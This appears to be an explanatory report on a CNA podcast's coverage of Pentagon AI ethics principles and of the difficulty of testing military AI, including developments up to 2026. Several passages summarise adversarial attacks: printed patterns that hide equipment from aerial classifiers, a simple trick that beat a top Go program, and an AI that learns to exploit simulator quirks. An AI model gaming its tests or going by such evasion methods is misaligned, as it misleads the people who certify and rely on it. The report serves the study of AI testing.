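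Critics often say that ethical principles are much easier to write than to apply, and the hosts gave this problem some attention. In July 2021 they discussed a survey by Pew and Elon University in which 68 percent of 602 leaders in the field expected that most AI systems would not follow ethical principles within the next decade. They also discussed a survey by the analytics company FICO, in which 65 percent of companies could not explain how their AI models reached particular predictions and only 22 percent had an AI ethics board. In June 2022 two CNA colleagues, Kaia Haney and Heather Roff, joined them for an episode on responsible AI that dealt partly with why organizations find such ideas hard to put into practice.

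The surveys are only indirect evidence about the Pentagon, because a company may face no consequences for ignoring its own ethics statement, while the deputy secretary of defense can order an office to comply and ask for a report. But the FICO result is directly relevant to traceability. If two-thirds of companies cannot explain their models' predictions, military buyers will have trouble getting auditable systems from them, whatever the policy requires.

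The JAIC replied that people learn to apply principles by working with them. In 2020 it ran a pilot course, Responsible AI Champions, in which staff from different parts of the center worked through what each principle would mean at each stage of a project. This matched Shanahan's general view of AI, as he had told the Senate that there was "no substitute" for starting a project and learning from it, though he also wanted wider training. In November 2020 the hosts covered the JAIC's education strategy for the whole department, which included requirements for what different staff should know. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because trained staff can still disagree about what "appropriate" means, and the JAIC had no power to settle such an argument inside the Army or the Navy.

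The principles gained more force in January 2023, when the department's revised directive on autonomous weapons required the AI in such weapons to be consistent with the principles. The hosts discussed the revision on 10 February, in their second-to-last episode, with two specialists in maritime law and policy from the Naval Postgraduate School.

### The CDAO and the principles in 2026

The CDAO has continued since the podcast ended. By March 2024 it had an "algorithmic warfare group", a name similar to that of Maven's original team, and one of the group's division chiefs spoke at CSIS's *Scaling AI-enabled Capabilities at the DOD* (2024). The office has since lost some independence. It is now under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who described overseeing it and DARPA in No Priors' *AI and the Future of Warfare* (2026). Griffin was planning the Pentagon's AI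 office in April 2018, when he held the position Michael has now.

The principles' current status is less clear. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a new AI strategy in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas, along with changes to the department's innovation offices, which Mission Matters' *Techquisition* discussed the next day. The strategy gives "responsible AI" a different meaning, rejecting models with ideological "tuning" and calling for models free of company usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. It also requires the department to include "any lawful use" terms in its AI contracts.

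In that document, Hegseth did not withdraw the five principles, and they do not strictly conflict with it. An official can insist on any lawful use and still require testing, audits and an off switch. But the principles were meant to require more than the law does, since the department already had to obey the law in 2020. The department now presses its suppliers to accept any lawful use, as Google did in its contract of April 2026, in which human oversight is little more than a stated intention.

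## What did the hosts say about testing and trusting military AI?

Ilachinski and Broyles gave their broadest assessment of AI in a live panel that CNA released on 1 February 2019. According to CNA, they covered the field's history, buzzwords, and hits and misses, and discussed some of the challenges that make AI "far from a panacea". Much of their later coverage dealt with a narrower doubt about whether anyone can tell, before a military AI system goes into use, that it will work.

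Broyles had already discussed the risks of military AI in 2018 with Larry Lewis, the director of CNA's AI center. They began with four common fears listed in CNA's *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love AI*: that AI will destroy the world, that lethal autonomy is unethical, that nobody will be accountable for it, and that it lacks "discrimination", the ability to tell combatants from civilians. They then turned to more practical risks in military operations, in supporting work such as training and test and evaluation, and in law and policy.

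The title and the order of topics suggest that Broyles and Lewis thought the practical risks deserved more attention. But the two lists overlap. For example, testers can measure how often a system mistakes a civilian for a combatant, at least in the conditions they think to test.

### Ilachinski's case against existing tests

The clearest statement by either host on testing is in *Artificial Intelligence & Autonomy*, a report CNA issued in October 2017. In it, Ilachinski (2017) called the Pentagon's testing practices "wholly inadequate" for autonomous systems that learn from experience. Broyles approved the report for CNA, but this does not show that he agreed with all of it.

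An autonomous system, as Ilachinski defined it, chooses its own course of action to reach a goal and has to respond to situations that nobody programmed it for. He gave four reasons why such systems are hard to test:

- The system can be in far too many internal states for anyone to check them all.
- Its behavior depends on its surroundings, so testers would have to cover every combination of system and environment.
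- Complex systems that adapt will sometimes do things nobody expected, and existing tests are too coarse to catch this.
- Testers work in closed, scripted settings, but an operator's trust in a machine is not a trait of the machine that they can measure there.

If a drone's behavior depends on 20 conditions, such as light, wind and the number of vehicles nearby, and each can take five values, there are 5 to the power of 20, or about 95 trillion, combinations. A simulator running a thousand tests a second would need about 3,000 years to test them all. Testers must therefore choose a tiny sample and hope that the cases they leave out are not very different.

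Learning makes this worse, because a system that keeps learning changes after it passes its test. Ilachinski wanted the department to retest and recertify such systems at intervals based on each system's history.

Ilachinski also found a contradiction in the Pentagon's policy. Directive 3000.09, its 2012 rule on autonomous weapons, required tests to include "unanticipated emergent behavior" and required weapons to work against "adaptive adversaries". He said existing test methods did not account for either.

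### Why a good test score can mislead

In June 2018, the hosts discussed a Berkeley and MIT study of image classifiers. The classifiers did well on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten categories, but lost 4 to 15 percent of their accuracy on similar new pictures, according to CNA.

For a classifier that gets 95 of every 100 standard pictures right, losing 4 to 15 points of accuracy would raise its mistakes from 5 in 100 to between 9 and 20, roughly two to four times as many. This was also a mild test, since the researchers wanted the new pictures to resemble the old ones. Drone video from a different country or season would differ much more.

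Lisa Porter, then a senior Pentagon research official, told a House subcommittee in December 2018 that AI systems typically perform poorly on data unlike their training data. She added that systems built for commercial use might not work well for the military, so the Pentagon needed performance measures suited to each task (Cronk, 2018, *Artificial intelligence experts address getting capabilities to warfighters*).

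Two programs with the same test score can also behave differently in use. On 4 December 2020 the hosts discussed a paper on this by 40 authors from Google, who called the cause "underspecification". Training usually starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same data produce different programs. Both can get the same score if the test leaves out the cases on which they differ. Suppose two programs each find 95 percent of the trucks in desert footage, one by their shape and the other by their shadows. The program that relies on shadows will fail under heavy cloud, and testers could not have predicted this from the desert scores. Testers therefore have to check each trained program in the conditions where it will be used, and check again after every retraining.

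The hosts discussed many similar cases. In January 2022 they covered MIT research on classifiers that stayed accurate even after researchers grayed out most of the picture, a finding CNA called "worrisome". Such a classifier must be using something other than the object itself. The next month they reported that over 70 percent of the validation scenes in public data for self-driving cars were missing at least one label. In those scenes, a program could be marked wrong for correctly detecting a pedestrian the human labelers had missed.

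Some of the failures were in medicine. In July 2021 the hosts discussed a hospital warning system for sepsis that missed 67 percent of cases in an outside study, although its developer disputed the result. An army may have no way to check a targeting system against real results until a war starts, whereas a hospital can compare a program's warnings with what happens to its patients every week.

### Dogfights, test flights and Go

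The simulated dogfights of August 2020 were part of DARPA's Air Combat Evolution program. AI programs from eight competitors fought each other. The winner, from Heron Systems, then fought a human pilot, who wore a virtual-reality headset and never lined up a valid shot. Ilachinski and Broyles discussed the contest's result and its limitations.

The main limitation was that the contest took place entirely in a simulator, which contains only the physics and sensor errors that its programmers put in. A program can learn to exploit the simulator's quirks as easily as it learns the principles of air combat. The contest was also simple, but by April 2021, when the hosts returned to the subject, DARPA was adding new weapons and more aircraft to the simulation and planning live tests for later that year.

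In their last episode, the hosts reported 12 test flights of an AI-flown F-16. The flights took place in December 2022 and lasted over 17 hours in total, according to CNA's *All Good Things*. They refuted the objection that AI could fly only in a simulator, but 12 flights provide little evidence of reliability. A system that failed on one flight in five would still have about a 7 percent chance of completing 12 without a failure (0.8 to the power of 12). To show that failures are rarer than one in a thousand, testers would need thousands of flights, or a simulator they had good reason to trust.

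The same episode covered Kellin Pelrine's 14-to-one win over a top Go program, which is a good example of what ordinary testing misses, although CNA does not connect it with the F-16. Top Go programs had been beating the best human players for years, so they would have looked superhuman in almost any test against normal opponents. Pelrine looked for a weakness, as an enemy would, and won with what CNA called a "not super-difficult method".

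In his 2017 report, Ilachinski had described how AlphaGo, the program that beat the champion Lee Sedol at Go in 2016, played a move so strange that Lee left the room for 15 minutes. Ilachinski predicted that the military would know it had entered the "Robotic Age" when a weapon stunned its own operator in the same way. Pelrine's victory suggests that a weapon that usually performs very well could also surprise its operator by losing to a simple trick.

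The hosts covered several such tricks. In September 2020 they discussed Dutch research on hiding military equipment from image-recognition software used in aerial surveillance. The researchers used printed patterns, which worked but, according to CNA's note, had to be large. In November 2021 the hosts reported that people from a Chinese military engineering university had helped write a paper on a competition to fool image classifiers. The Pentagon was working on defenses, and in January 2022 the hosts covered a DARPA toolkit that lets developers try such attacks on their own models.

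### Predicting, understanding and trusting a system

On 20 November 2020, Arthur Holland Michel discussed *The Black Box, Unlocked*, his United Nations report on predictability and understandability, on the podcast. A system is predictable if people can tell in advance what it will do, and understandable if they can tell why it does it. A system can have one quality without the other. The designers of a Go program can be confident that it will win without being able to explain its moves. An engineer may also know exactly how a drone plans its route but be unable to say where it will fly, because that depends on what it encounters on the way.

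According to CNA's *A.I. in the Sky*, Holland Michel and the hosts also talked about how hard it is to write definitions that allow a meaningful global discussion. At the UN, for example, governments could all agree that weapons must be "predictable" but mean quite different things by it.

In 2017, Ilachinski thought developers faced a basic tradeoff between very high performance and an AI whose workings people understand. A study that he and Broyles covered in December 2021 gives some reason to think the tradeoff is less strict. Researchers from DeepMind and Google Brain, working with the former chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, found strong evidence that AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess, had developed concepts that humans can understand. But they were studying a finished program with a champion's help, and an operator in combat would lack the time and expert help for that kind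 of analysis.

In a June 2022 discussion with Heather Roff and Kaia Haney, the hosts returned to a medical study in which an algorithm could identify patients' race from X-rays and CT scans even after researchers had removed identifying features, according to CNA's *RAI, consumers’ co-operative*. The researchers could not explain how it did so. One of the Pentagon's ethical principles commits the department to minimizing unintended bias, and the study shows that deleting race from the data may not achieve this. Testers would have to compare the system's results for different groups, which requires them to know each person's race.

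Users may not trust even a system that passes every test. In *Trust, Trustworthiness, and Assurance of AI and Autonomy*, David Tate of the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research center that works for the Pentagon, argues that it is "simply wrong" to think that design and testing can build trust into a system. He distinguishes several kinds of trust and argues that each needs further deliberate work. Colonel Kenneth Jones of the Marine Corps Warfighting Lab told Fed Gov Today that operators will need thousands of hours with autonomous systems before they fully trust them, as pilots did with early aircraft.

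But Ilachinski cited a warning from the Defense Science Board, another Pentagon advisory panel, that badly calibrated trust leads people to misuse autonomous systems. An operator will ignore a correct warning if they trust the system too little, or approve a bad target if they trust it too much.

### Contracts and rules

The JAIC responded to the shortage of AI testing partly by buying testing from suppliers. In February 2021 the hosts reported that the center had announced blanket purchase agreements for AI testing and evaluation. In these agreements the government settles terms with suppliers in advance, so offices can order what they need without holding a full competition each time. This would have helped small programs that had no AI testers of their own, but it didn't settle what a test had to show before a system could be used.

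For weapons, the main rule is still Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon revised in January 2023. The revision kept the central testing requirements of 2012, including realistic trials and reliable performance against adversaries who adapt. Both versions require senior officials to approve most fully autonomous lethal weapons before development and again before fielding. Ilachinski's 2017 statement that the directive "expressly prohibits" such weapons is a common misreading. Testing matters a lot because the officials have to rely on its results when they decide whether to approve a weapon.

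### The case for faster testing

Slow testing also has drawbacks, and Ilachinski's report contains some of the best evidence for this. He cited an average of 91 months for a Pentagon program to get from its first study of the options to a usable system, and 81 months for information technology programs. In roughly that time, commercial researchers went from early experiments with deep learning to building a system that beat the world's best Go players, so a military AI system that takes seven years to arrive will be badly out of date.

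Delay can also lead to deaths. In October 2021, Lewis told the hosts about ways AI could protect civilians in war. If such a tool works, civilians it could have saved will die during each year of testing. But a faulty tool could cause more deaths than having no tool, for example by wrongly showing a pilot that a building is empty.

In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts at the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which Congress requires the Pentagon to have and which oversees the services' tests of major weapons. He said the office did redundant work that slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025).

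Jack Shanahan, the JAIC's first director, had warned against fielding AI systems as fast as possible out of fear of losing to China. He said troops would then discover in battle that the systems do not work as intended, while "the adversary always gets a vote" (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*).

Shanahan was speaking at the launch of *Safe and Effective* (2025), a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. *Safe and Effective* suggests that some testing could be both faster and better. It points out that the safety rules for tests assume a crew on board, and that the Pentagon could adapt them for uncrewed aircraft and vehicles. It also recommends involving testers and operators early, when mistakes are cheapest to fix, and making contractors disclose which parts of a system use AI, so that testers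 do not miss "hidden AI". Ilachinski's two complaints, that testing was inadequate and that acquisition was too slow, are compatible because better testing need not take longer. Frequent short tests during development would suit a learning system better than one long test at the end.

### Testing in 2025 and 2026

Two guidebooks the Pentagon published in 2025 cover much of what Ilachinski found missing in 2017. Under the February guidebook on AI-enabled systems, testers should examine emergent behavior, teamwork between people and machines, and "calibrated trust", meaning that users rely on a system only as far as its performance justifies (Department of Defense's *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025)). The methods in the September guidebook on autonomous systems include continuous testing, deliberate attacks on the system, and "runtime assurance", which monitors a system while it operates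 and steps in if it does something unsafe (Department of Defense's *DT&E of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025)).

Both guidebooks are about developmental testing, which engineers use to find and fix faults while they build a system. Operational testing comes later and checks whether ordinary troops can use the system in realistic conditions. Hegseth ordered the office that independently oversees the services' operational tests cut from 94 employees to 30 civilians and 15 service members. In Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025), former officials said the office's second opinions might get worse but safety might not suffer. Others accepted that weapons could reach troops sooner but feared the loss of independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*.

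A year later the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) that the cuts had done some damage. The test office had 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 that June and 45 by January 2026. It also shortened the list of programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025, but that was a cut of about a third, while the civilian staff shrank by half. The officers who assess individual programs told GAO that they now had more programs each, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented flaws.

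GAO looked at weapons of every kind, so its findings do not show how AI systems have fared. But AI needs specialist testers more than most technologies do, and needs them repeatedly, because each retraining can change how a system behaves. The officers also worried that the services could avoid some operational tests by using the "middle tier" of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons that is becoming more common. AI developers have good reason to want a fast route, since their products go out of date quickly.
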